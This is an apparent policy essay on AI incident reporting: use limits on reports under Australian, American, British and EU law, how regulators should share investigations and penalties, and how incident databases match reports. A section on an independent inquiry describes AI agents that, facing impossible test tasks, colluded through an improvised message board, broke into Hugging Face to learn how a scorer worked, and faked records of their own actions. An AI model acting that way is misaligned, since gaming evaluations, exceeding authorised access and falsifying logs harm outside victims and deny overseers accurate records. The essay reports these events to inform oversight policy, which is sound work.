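Having plenty of reports doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the FAA's radar data from the previous seven years contained 4,067 encounters in which an airplane and a helicopter on one of two nearby routes came within 1,000 feet of each other, including 348 in which they were 500 feet apart or less. The NTSB's *Midair Collision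 PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review the available data among the causes, and the lack of effective data sharing between the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor.

A contractor at the airport's control tower had raised concerns about the helicopter routes with the tower's manager. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* describes testimony that air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because the reports made the facility look bad. Controllers could have written to NASA in confidence throughout this period, but NASA could only have passed their warnings to the FAA, which already had the radar data.

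## What may an authority do with a report made to another?

There are so few frontier developers that removing names from a report won't hide its source for long. A firm's protection therefore depends mainly on use limits, which are legal rules on what an authority may do with the information in a report. Legislatures have written several for cyber incidents. These vary considerably in strength, and none of those below shields a firm from liability for the incident itself.

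### Four kinds of protection

Suppose a developer's agent breaks into another company's servers. The developer reports the break-in to a cybersecurity agency that can't fine it, and discloses that an engineer saw the agent using the internet in May and didn't stop it. A regulator that could fine the developer would like to know this. The table shows what that regulator could still do under each kind of protection, and what the developer would lose by reporting.

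| Protection | What the regulator may still do | Expected cost of reporting ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy from the public | Get the report from the agency and use it as evidence | 10.5 |
| Ban on using the report as evidence | Read about the engineer in the report, demand the engineer's messages and use those | 9.5 |
| Ban on using leads from the report as well | Fine the developer if it learns of the break-in some other way | 3.5 |
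| Immunity for the break-in | Nothing, though victims may still be able to sue | 0.5 |

The costs use the earlier invented amounts: a $10 million penalty, a $10 million surcharge for concealment, a 30% chance of discovery and $0.5 million to prepare a report. They are also based on the assumptions that a regulator with a lead can prove its case from other evidence 90% of the time, and that a firm that told the agency escapes the surcharge. Staying silent has an expected cost of $6 million. Reporting costs more than that under the first two protections, so the firm would say nothing.

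A ban on evidence saves the firm only $1 million, while a ban on leads saves it much more. Even a ban on leads may not be enough to persuade the firm to report an incident that outsiders are unlikely to discover. If the chance of discovery is 5%, staying silent and reporting under a ban on leads both have an expected cost of $1 million.

### Australia's limited-use rule

Australia has one of the stronger limits on what an authority may do with a report made to another. According to *Australia's Cyber Security Bill 2024*, a commentary by the law firm HWL Ebsworth, the government was responding to the fact that firms were cooperating less, less well and less promptly with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

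The Australian Government's *Cyber Security Act 2024* (2024) protects information that an affected business voluntarily gives to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the official who leads the government's response to serious incidents. The Coordinator may not use or disclose the information to investigate most breaches of the law by that business or to take enforcement action over them, which in effect bars its use as a lead. The information is also inadmissible against the business in most proceedings.

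Officials may use the information to investigate a crime by the business but not as evidence at the trial, unless the charge is giving false information or obstructing officials. This ban doesn't apply to coroners' inquiries or royal commissions, so an inquiry into a death could still use the report.

The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Limited Use for the National Cyber Security Coordinator* warns firms that the limited use rule is "not a 'safe harbour'". Regulators can still use their own powers to demand the same facts from the firm, and the firm must still meet every existing duty to report. In the department's example, criminals publish the personal details of a telecoms company's customers. The Coordinator can brief the state agencies that will have to replace driving licences, and those agencies must observe the same limits. The company also files a report with its own regulator,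 and the rule does not protect that report even if it contains identical facts.

The rule suits AI developers poorly because it protects the business affected by an incident, and an AI developer may have caused the incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to argue that its own agent's breach had an indirect impact on it. If a hospital tells the Coordinator that a developer's agent broke in, the limits protect the hospital but don't stop an enforcement body from investigating the developer. The department lists investigating "the perpetrator" among the permitted uses, presumably meaning human criminals.

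### The American cyber laws

The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* gives reports made under CIRCIA similar protections. No federal, state or local government may use information obtained solely through a firm's report to CISA to regulate or fine that firm. The report is exempt from public-records laws. American courts and regulators may not order the firm to produce the report or admit it as evidence, and the same applies to documents the firm created only to prepare it. As in Australia, investigators may use the report to pursue crimes arising from the incident.

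The ban on regulatory use does not apply to a regulator that expressly lets firms meet its own reporting duty by reporting to CISA. Congress made this exception because the regulator would otherwise lose the use of information that it can now demand directly. The exception matters for any shared reporting channel, because a firm that files only with CISA may lose the ban's protection. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer to file both reports.

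Mascellino notes that until CIRCIA's mandatory reporting begins, a programme for critical infrastructure can protect information that companies report voluntarily. The U.S. Code requires companies to mark a written submission as voluntary. State and local governments then need the company's written consent to share the information, and may use it only to protect infrastructure or to investigate or prosecute crimes.

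The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers less. It protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", roughly the technical details that help others recognise or block an attack. A description of the software flaw that an agent exploited would probably qualify, but the engineer's failure to act in May would not.

Under the U.S. Code, governments may not use shared cyber threat indicators to regulate a firm's "lawful activities", but this limit may not protect a firm whose conduct was unlawful. Firms that share indicators in the approved way are immune from lawsuits over the sharing, but not from lawsuits over the attack.

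The 2015 Act is also close to expiring. It has already lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), and a stopgap keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, is holding up a long-term renewal by insisting that it include a provision on speech, which has little to do with cybersecurity (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Information that firms shared before a lapse stays protected, but they can't count on protection for what they share next month.

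Some AI incidents may also fall outside these laws. NIST, NSA and CISA point out that a control incident need not involve a cyberattack, and give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. If a developer reported such an incident through the agencies' voluntary channel, protections for cyber reports might not cover the report.

### Britain's promise not to pass it on

Britain relies on a promise by the authority that receives the report. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations deal with attacks, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can fine organisations for poor data protection. Clients sometimes ask whether telling the NCSC means telling the ICO, according to *ICO and NCSC sign joint MOU*, by the law firm Slaughter and May.

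Under the ICO's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) with the NCSC, when the NCSC is helping an organisation with an incident, it will not give the ICO information from that organisation without the organisation's consent. Inside Privacy's *ICO encourages organizations to cooperate with NCSC* quotes the clause. The memorandum is not a statute, but Reed Smith's *Boosting digital resilience* notes that disclosure without consent may breach a statutory duty of GCHQ's director.

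Information flows more freely in the other direction, from the ICO to the NCSC. Edgar writes that the ICO will send anonymised totals, and details of individual incidents of national significance. According to Aleksiev, the National Crime Agency made firms the same promise about consent in 2024. A bill would put a related rule into law for reports under Britain's network security regulations. The UK government says a recipient would need the consent of any identifiable business before passing on information for purposes outside those regulations. The bill was not yet law in September, when *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) described further changes to it.

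The British approach is simple enough for a manager to understand during a crisis. It also keeps leads from reaching the regulator, so no one has to police how the regulator uses them. But the promise binds only the bodies that made it, and the ICO can still require the organisation to report a personal data breach to it directly.

### The AI laws protect mainly secrecy

The laws written for AI protect reporters much less. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential, including trade secrets and source code. Article 55 extends this to incident reports from developers of the most capable models. Authorities may still exchange information and issue warnings, and Article 78 does not stop the AI Office from using a developer's report to fine that developer.

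California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar exemption. But California officials may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety, but they don't need the developer's consent. SB 53 doesn't limit what the recipients may do with the report.

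| Rule | Is the report secret from the public? | Can a regulator use it as evidence? | Can a regulator use it as a lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Act | Yes | Mostly no | No, except for crimes |
| CIRCIA | Yes | No, in American proceedings | No, unless the regulator accepts the report as its own; crimes are also an exception |
| 2015 Act | Yes | Not to regulate lawful activities | Not to regulate lawful activities |
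| UK agreement | Not covered | Only if the firm consents to sharing | Only if the firm consents to sharing |
| AI Act, Article 78 | Largely | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AI Office and the state offices could hardly promise, as the NCSC does, not to use reports, because they receive them partly to enforce the law. If governments want developers to disclose more than the legal minimum, they may need to protect the extra material more strongly or send it to a body with no power to punish.

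### Where a protection stops

A legal limit on how a report may be used binds only the authorities and courts subject to that law. Suppose a developer with offices in California and Germany gives CISA a full account of a break-in once CIRCIA's rule applies. California's Attorney General couldn't use the report to fine the developer, but a German data protection authority that obtained a copy could, because Congress has no power over it. A German court could also admit the report as evidence, though an American court would have to exclude it.

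Lawmakers have tried three main ways to close gaps like this. One is a consent rule, which lets the firm decide who else sees the report. This reassures firms, but a firm could withhold consent when the second authority is the one that could help the victims. A sensible rule would therefore exempt emergencies and, in them, let the first authority pass on the facts needed to stop the harm but not the account of who was at fault.

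Under an onward-sharing condition, the limits on using information still apply after it is passed on. Australia's Act binds government bodies and companies that receive information from the Coordinator, and a company that misuses confidential information can face a civil penalty. A companion Australian law extends the protection to information that the Coordinator sends to the Signals Directorate. Under CIRCIA, when another federal agency forwards a report to CISA, CISA must honour that agency's confidentiality duties if they are stricter. These conditions suit a shared reporting channel better than consent rules do, because nobody has to ask the firm's permission each time a report is passed on.

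The third device is a non-waiver clause, under which a firm doesn't lose legal privilege over a document merely by giving it to the government. CIRCIA and the 2015 Act both have such clauses, and Australia's Act has a similar one.

A non-waiver clause can't create privilege where none existed, and a foreign court will apply its own rules. The EU's highest court ruled in 2010 that a company's communications with its in-house lawyers aren't privileged in the Commission's competition investigations, whereas in the United States they often would be. It isn't clear that the same rule would apply under the AI Act, but a developer's lawyers would have to allow for that possibility.

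None of the three devices covers the firm's other disclosures. The 2015 Act doesn't restrict the lawful use of disclosures made outside it, even if they repeat what the firm shared under it. In the hospital example, the developer might make one protected report and four unprotected ones about the same break-in. The protection would then help only with facts that the four unprotected reports left out.

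### Sharing between governments

A government that wants to share a report abroad has to rely on an agreement with the recipient. Article 78 lets the Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, where necessary, if an agreement guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality. That would help keep a report from becoming public, but it doesn't bar the foreign regulator from using the report in its own case. Treaties on criminal evidence offer a better model. Many forbid the receiving country to use evidence for anything but the case in its request, unless the sending country agrees.

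The United States and China have announced a much less detailed arrangement. At the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House said the two countries had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both this statement and the one from China's State Council, which used nearly the same words but wrote "AI" instead of "SI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the governments also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House said would meet by November.

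*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced plans for an incident line before the summit, and that the two presidents finished without a formal AI agreement. In mid-November the line was still being developed and was to cover serious incidents involving each country's models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

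Little else is public. The two governments' sentences don't define an incident, set a deadline for an alert, or specify what the recipient may do with the alert. It is also unclear whether the channel would carry information from companies' reports or only messages between officials.

A full report on an escaped AI agent might explain how the agent got past its safeguards, which would interest a foreign competitor or intelligence service. An American firm that thought its report might reach the Chinese government would have a new reason to leave things out. To avoid this, the American government could send a short alert instead of the report. If an American firm's AI agent had got into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital would need to know which systems were affected, how to recognise and block the agent's activity, and whom to call. It wouldn't need to know what the firm's engineers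 had noticed or when. But even a short alert can reveal a weakness, and no court could make either government honour a limit on how it used the alert.

### What strong limits cost

Legislators and researchers could learn less about AI failures if reports stay secret. SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing reports to be sent to the legislature and, from January 2027, requiring an annual public summary with anonymised totals. But because there are so few developers, the totals may be too vague for anyone to learn much from them. CIRCIA also allows reports made to CISA to inform new cybersecurity rules, although regulators can't use them against the firms that submitted them.

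As a more ambitious remedy, Australia's Act establishes a Cyber Incident Review Board, which can review a serious incident once the emergency is over, require companies to produce documents, and publish its findings. The published report may not apportion blame or include sensitive information. This gives the public an explanation without giving regulators a case against the companies involved. A public register of report dates would also be compatible with strong limits on the reports themselves.

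The drawback for victims is more serious. Under CIRCIA, a patient harmed after a cyber incident couldn't obtain the hospital's report to CISA, or drafts that the hospital wrote only for that report. The usual reply is that the underlying facts remain available. CIRCIA's text supports this, since plaintiffs can still obtain emails, logs and other records that a firm made for any other reason, even if the firm attached them to its report.

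In practice, though, the other records may be poor. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often tell investigators not to write a final report. If the only complete account of a failure is the one prepared for CISA, the patient's lawyers may have to reconstruct what happened from raw logs. A large hospital group could afford that, but an individual patient probably couldn't without a lawyer willing to take the risk. A duty to keep a plain factual record, separate from the protected report, would remove much of this problem.

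The same reply is weaker for regulators, because they need to know there is something to look for. In the hospital example, the radiology company, the hospital group and the patient all know that something went wrong, so a regulator has several independent ways to find out. If an agent escapes its limits during training and affects nobody outside the firm, the developer may hold all the evidence. A regulator could demand the logs but would have no reason to ask for them. If the chance of discovery is 5%, a ban on leads would leave the firm unpunished 19 times out of 20, almost as often as immunity would.

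A regulator with independent evidence might still have trouble proving that the evidence didn't come from the report. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress in 1987 on the condition that prosecutors wouldn't use the testimony against him. They had gathered much of their evidence beforehand, but an appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990 because his televised testimony might have influenced the witnesses. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case. North's was a criminal trial under constitutional rules that don't protect companies in the same way, but an AI firm's lawyers could make a similar argument about a regulator that had read a protected report.

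CIRCIA's ban covers information obtained "solely" through a report, and Australia's limits on later recipients don't apply to information those recipients "otherwise obtained". Neither provision specifies who must prove where the information came from. A regulator could protect itself by recording what it knew before it opened a report, or by keeping the report away from its enforcement staff.

These drawbacks are easiest to accept for near misses. A near miss leaves no victim who needs evidence, and regulators would probably never have heard of most near misses otherwise, so a ban on using reports as leads gives up few penalties in exchange for information that could prevent a disaster. The drawbacks are harder to accept for incidents that hurt people outside the firm, because the victims need the facts and the law already requires many of the reports. The hardest case is a near miss that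 shows a developer to be dangerously careless. The ban would keep the regulator from acting on that warning unless the law let the first authority pass on evidence of a continuing danger.

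## Who should investigate when several authorities may?

A report gives the firm's own account of an incident, and somebody has to check it and find out why the incident happened. In the hospital example, authorities in Germany, Brussels and California could each ask for the agent's logs and question the same engineers. Some would want to prevent the next break-in, and others to find out whether anyone had broken the law. One investigation can't easily do both, because people who expect a penalty answer questions more guardedly.

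### Causes and fault

An inquiry into causes covers everything that contributed to an incident, including decisions that were lawful and looked sensible at the time. An inquiry into fault is narrower because it only has to establish whether a particular person or organisation breached a legal duty.

Suppose the hospital's agent got into the radiology company's system with an old password that still worked. Someone investigating the causes would want to know why nobody had cancelled the password, why the agent broke in when it couldn't find the scan, and why it took six days to trace the intrusion. A regulator could win a case by proving only that the radiology company should have cancelled the password. The company might deserve a fine, but fining it wouldn't stop agents from breaking into systems when they get stuck.

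### How the NTSB separates them

The usual model for an inquiry into causes is the NTSB, the American accident investigator, which cannot penalise anyone. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, its investigations have no opposing sides and are not meant to determine anyone's rights or liabilities.

Under the U.S. Code (2017), NTSB investigations generally take priority over those of other federal agencies, which may take part but may not help decide the probable cause. The NTSB also has the first right to the wreckage, according to the rules on FindLaw. Anyone who knowingly conceals part of a crashed aircraft without authority can go to prison for up to 10 years. If the Attorney General finds signs that an intentional crime caused the accident, the FBI takes over the lead.

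The NTSB has about 400 employees for roughly 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, according to the agency's *The Party System*. It copes partly by borrowing experts from the organisations involved, which it calls parties. After a plane crash, these usually include the airline and the manufacturers of the aircraft and its engines. The FAA is always a party to aviation investigations, and the NTSB chooses the others. Lawyers may not take part. The parties' experts help gather the facts and check the factual reports, which then become public. The NTSB alone analyses the facts, though parties can submit proposed findings.

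The U.S. Code bars the use of any part of the NTSB's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. The factual reports are admissible under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), so a bereaved family can use the measurements and records but has to find its own expert to explain what they mean. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes how a federal court enforced the bar in *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology*, striking out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

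The bar gives companies limited protection. It covers only damages suits, and the FAA, which can penalise an airline, is present while investigators collect the facts. Airlines cooperate anyway, partly because the NTSB can compel evidence and partly because parties to an investigation can correct factual mistakes. A similar system for AI incidents could probably work without complete secrecy from regulators if its investigators had similar powers.

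The party system also has a fairness problem. AOPA's *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation* says that pilots and their families are rarely parties, while manufacturers get access to the evidence and a chance to comment. In an AI case, the developer would have the same advantage over an injured patient. Victims with relevant expertise, such as Hugging Face's security engineers, should therefore be parties too.

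### Four ways to divide the work

When several authorities may investigate the same incident, they can work separately, let one of them lead, form a joint team, or rely on an independent fact-finder. The ratings below are judgments based on how such inquiries usually work.

| Arrangement | Speed | Evidence | Independence | Willingness to talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel inquiries | Quick to start; slow for the firm, which answers similar questions several times | Authorities can compare accounts, but may collect the same records twice | Strong, because no single authority can bury the case | Low: each interview may feed another penalty |
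| Lead authority | Quick, unless authorities dispute who leads | One consistent file, but the lead may neglect questions outside its own law | Only as good as the lead's | Moderate: one counterpart, which can still impose a penalty |
| Joint team | Slow to set up, then fairly quick | Broad expertise and one set of interviews | Moderate: members can check one another | Low, unless all members agree on use limits |
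| Independent fact-finder | First facts within weeks, full analysis perhaps a year or more | Best on causes, if it can compel records | Strong, if regulators and firms don't control it | Highest, if the law protects interviews |

American road accidents are an example of parallel work. The NTSB chooses which accidents to investigate and works alongside any state inquiry, and both sides must coordinate so that each gets the information it needs in time, according to Counsel Stack's *49 U.S.C. § 1131*. When one authority is supposed to lead, it is often hard to decide which. In 2000, Congress gave the NTSB and the Coast Guard a year to clarify when the NTSB would lead investigations of major accidents at sea.

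Authorities can evidently agree on facts without agreeing on a penalty. In 2020 the British and Australian privacy regulators opened a joint investigation into Clearview AI, which had built a facial-recognition database from photographs on the web. They shared the investigative work, but each applied its own country's laws. Australia ordered the company to delete its images of Australians, and Britain fined it £7.5 million.

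For a serious AI incident, it seems best to have an independent fact-finder and a lead authority for enforcement. The fact-finder would copy the logs, interview the engineers and give the same factual record to every authority entitled to it. Interviews and the analysis of causes would stay out of penalty cases, because engineers would otherwise treat the fact-finder as one more regulator. EU law on air accidents already protects witness statements this way, although a national authority or court can release them if the benefit outweighs the harm. For a minor incident, a lead authority alone would be cheaper and good enough.

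CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wants an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, wants a government agency that can demand whatever it needs to establish an incident's cause, including some access to a model's inner workings.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The closest thing to an independent inquiry into an AI incident so far was voluntary. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave access to two employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

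The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment. They received about 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised, and roughly 1,300 unredacted transcripts that included the models' reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI let them use its models for free to analyse the data, and the investigators valued this use at about $400,000.

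They had agreed on seven questions with OpenAI:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did their reasoning develop?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the design of the test contribute?

OpenAI requested the last question, and the answer was useful. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the intended method. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another and began to cooperate. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. Any developer that runs similar tests can learn from the finding about impossible tasks, which an inquiry into fault might have paid little attention to.

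More worryingly, at least 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' own actions. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler ones. An AI accident board would therefore have to consider that the agents under investigation may have altered the logs.

Wijk and colleagues are unusually frank about the limits of their work. They could not run the internal model that made up about 95% of the attackers, and they had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although instances of Sol had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators wrote that the only information it removed that was important to their conclusions was some details of how the internal model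 was trained, and they marked those redactions in the text.

The agreed scope was a bigger limitation. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the security failures that let the agents out, OpenAI's handling of the incident and its plans to prevent another. The inquiry did not cover what OpenAI's staff knew in May or why they didn't stop it, which a regulator would probably care about most. OpenAI published its own report on the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), but the investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not check it.

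The inquiry also improved a great deal after its original deadline. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It then invited the investigators back twice, and on the last visit gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. They substantially revised their report. Without the extra visits, they would have had to rely on a much narrower selection. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visit, but investigators should be able to return without an invitation.

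### Should independent inquiries be mandatory?

GovAI argues that governments should require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. It writes that the voluntary inquiries of 2026 produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was narrow. Reporting an incident to the EU does not trigger an outside investigation or require the developer to share what it learns with other firms.

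METR wants more than OpenAI gave it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse training data. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and suggested legislation if firms won't voluntarily grant the kind of access the NTSB has.

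The strongest reason for a legal duty is that a firm can refuse a voluntary inquiry when the findings would damage it most. Outside investigators may also soften their criticism if they hope to be invited back. I have no evidence that METR or Redwood did so, but they shouldn't have to face the temptation.

The EU already has some of the necessary powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model. But it doesn't have to use these powers after an incident, and the experts would be working for an authority that can fine the developer. Few interviewees might speak candidly under those conditions, even if the inquiry obtained plenty of documents.

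A mandatory scheme would also need staff. A team of three can't investigate every escaped agent, and most people with the right skills work for developers. It would help to follow the NTSB, which borrows experts from the companies involved but does the analysis alone. GovAI adds that the rules should specify which data developers must preserve. The METR inquiry supports this, because automatic resets had erased parts of many transcripts. It would also be sensible to make developers keep a working copy of any model involved in a serious incident.

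### Coordinating the penalties

Even if authorities share an investigation, each may impose its own penalty. Many companies weigh this risk when deciding whether to disclose misconduct, according to NYU's *DOJ Calls Foul On Duplicative Corporate Penalties*. In May 2018 the US Justice Department adopted a policy against such "piling on".

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordination of Parallel Criminal, Civil, Regulatory, and Administrative Proceedings* requires the department's branches to coordinate to avoid unnecessary duplicate penalties for the same misconduct. Prosecutors should also try, where appropriate, to take account of what a company pays to other federal, state, local or foreign authorities. They can consider how serious the misconduct was and how promptly the company disclosed it to the department. The department assesses that disclosure separately from disclosures to anyone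 else, so an early report to the EU's AI Office wouldn't necessarily count.

Penalty credit means that one authority subtracts from its own penalty what another has already imposed. *Guidance on Coordinating Corporate Resolution Penalties* (Galeotti, 2025) sets out how the department's Criminal Division decides whether to give credit. A company must ask well before it settles with the other authority, and gets no credit if it makes no meaningful attempt to coordinate. Prosecutors generally won't subtract a fine that goes into a state's general treasury, because a federal criminal fine would go to a fund for crime victims. This puts victims first, but it means a developer could not count on credit for a state AI fine. Credit is even less certain because the guidance creates no enforceable rights.

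The AI Act comes closer to linking credit with reporting. When national authorities set fines under Article 99, they must consider fines that other authorities have imposed for the same conduct, and whether the firm itself notified them of the violation, but they don't have to reduce the fine for either reason. Article 101, which covers the Commission's fines on developers of general-purpose models, mentions neither factor.

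The link matters in the earlier example, where three regulators can each impose a $10 million penalty but only one gives a discount for reporting. If each regulator subtracts what the others have imposed, a firm that reports pays $10 million in penalties plus $1.5 million in reporting costs.

| Who gets penalty credit | Cost of reporting ($m) | Cost of silence ($m) | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
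| Nobody | 26.5 | 18 | Doesn't monitor, and hides any incident it learns of |
| Every firm, for penalties and surcharges | 11.5 | 6 | Monitors, but hides what it finds |
| Every firm, for penalties only | 11.5 | 12 | Reports what it knows, but doesn't monitor |
| Only firms that report | 11.5 | 18 | Monitors and reports |

Giving every firm the credit protects those that don't monitor. Under the earlier assumptions about monitoring, a firm that doesn't monitor would have an expected cost of $1.6 million a year, compared with $2.5 million for one that monitors and reports. If only firms that report get the credit, the expected cost of not monitoring rises to $2.8 million.

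The credit should cover only penalties for the same harm, so a fine for leaking patient records shouldn't reduce a fine for the stroke patient's injury. It also shouldn't cover penalties for misleading an authority, such as those Cruise paid. Like the discounts discussed earlier, the credit weakens the incentive to prevent incidents, so it may be too generous where an incident could be catastrophic.

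### Holding a place with several authorities

A firm also needs to know that reporting to one authority first won't make it lose leniency from the others. EU competition law has a procedure for this, because immunity goes only to the first firm to confess, and a firm that applies to one authority could otherwise lose its place with another while it prepares the paperwork.

Under the EU's *Leniency Programmes for Secret Cartels*, a company that applies to the Commission for leniency over a cartel affecting more than three member states can also send short summary applications to national authorities. A summary lists the companies, products and countries involved, describes the conduct and its duration, and indicates where the evidence is likely to be. The Commission deals with the company while deciding whether to take the case.

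Suppose a company applies to the Commission on 1 March and sends France a summary the same day. In September the Commission declines the case, and France asks for a full application by the end of October. If the company meets that deadline, France treats the full application as if it had arrived on 1 March, so the company stays ahead of a rival that confessed to France in June.

The procedure took time to establish. Twenty-two member states missed the 2021 deadline for adopting the directive that contains it, but the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council and the European Parliament* (2024) found that all member states now had leniency programmes with uniform rules. Companies still have to file with each authority separately. The law firm De Brauw (2019) objected that this fell short of a one-stop shop, partly because many authorities wouldn't accept applications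 in English.

An AI developer is usually racing to report an incident before others discover it. It could send its full report to a lead authority and a one-page summary to the others, and the summary would fix the date on which it came forward. If another authority later took up the case, the developer would keep its discount and its penalty credit, provided that it supplied the full account on time and the summary had described the same incident. This would remove much of the advantage of telling only the friendliest regulator. The developer could still face claims for compensation, as companies can under the EU's cartel rules.

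### When a second inquiry is worth its cost

An authority should have a specific reason to start a second investigation. A second investigation takes up engineers' time and gives the firm a reason to share less in the first, since the firm can't be sure the matter will ever close.

A distinct legal interest can justify a second investigation. The Belgian postal company bpost was fined over its discounts first by the postal regulator and then by the competition authority. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that two such cases are allowed if clear rules provide for them, the authorities coordinate, the proceedings are close together in time, and the combined penalty is proportionate. In the hospital example, a privacy authority and the AI Office have different interests, because one protects the patients' records and the other checks the developer's safeguards. California, New York and Illinois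 would have nearly the same interest under their AI laws, so one of them could usually investigate for all three.

Doubt about the first authority's independence can also justify a second investigation. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, the official joint investigation included the agency that regulated offshore drilling, though its supervision of the industry was in question. A separate presidential commission criticised that supervision in January 2011, eight months before the joint team finished. An AI authority might need a similar outside check if it had approved the developer's safety plan or if its government relied heavily on the developer's models.

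New evidence can also justify reopening a case. If the logs from RubyGems contradicted OpenAI's account, the AI Office would have good reason to look again, even if its first inquiry was thorough. It should start from the existing record and request only what is missing. A second authority that only wants to repeat the interviews or collect its own fine should rely on the first inquiry.

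## How can authorities match reports and find what was left out?

An authority can rely on another's inquiry only if somebody notices that both have reports about the same incident. This takes some work in the hospital example, because the radiology company reports an unknown intruder and the developer reports a misbehaving model. Once officials know that the two reports describe the same break-in, they can compare them and look for gaps, which is how California learned what Cruise had left out. Public incident databases have faced the same matching problem for years, mostly with news articles instead of official reports.

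### How the public databases count

The AI Incident Database keeps an incident separate from the reports about it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines a report as a source document, such as an article or a court filing, and an incident as the editors' own short record of the event. Many reports can support one incident. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the editors add the regulator's notice to the existing incident record rather than creating a second one. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, so counting each report as an incident would have overstated the number of incidents more than fourfold.

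*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a monitor that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs mainly with software. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated news. Software then finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model is used to check whether the new one belongs with any of them. The monitor collects articles for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. The Hugging Face story ran from July to late August, so it could easily have produced several entries.

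The OECD's monitor grows much faster than the AI Incident Database. The OECD's figures range from about 10 to about 30 incidents and hazards a day. Even the lower rate would add about 3,650 entries a year, about three times the AI Incident Database's total as of October 2025. Automatic collection and splitting one event into several entries probably explain some of the gap. Inclusion rules also contribute. The AI Incident Database counts near harm as an incident, but usually not if the system's own safeguard prevented the harm, and it generally excludes failures that occurred only in testing.

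Records also vary enormously in how many cases they cover. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two records, each about one person. For 2025 they found 12, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because a few of the records summarised a widespread problem. The number of records rose sixfold and the estimated harm at least five-thousandfold. Neither figure shows how much more dangerous chatbots became, since more people were using them and more journalists were writing about them. In *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, the OECD tracks each theme's share of media coverage and is careful not to present the results as incident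 rates.

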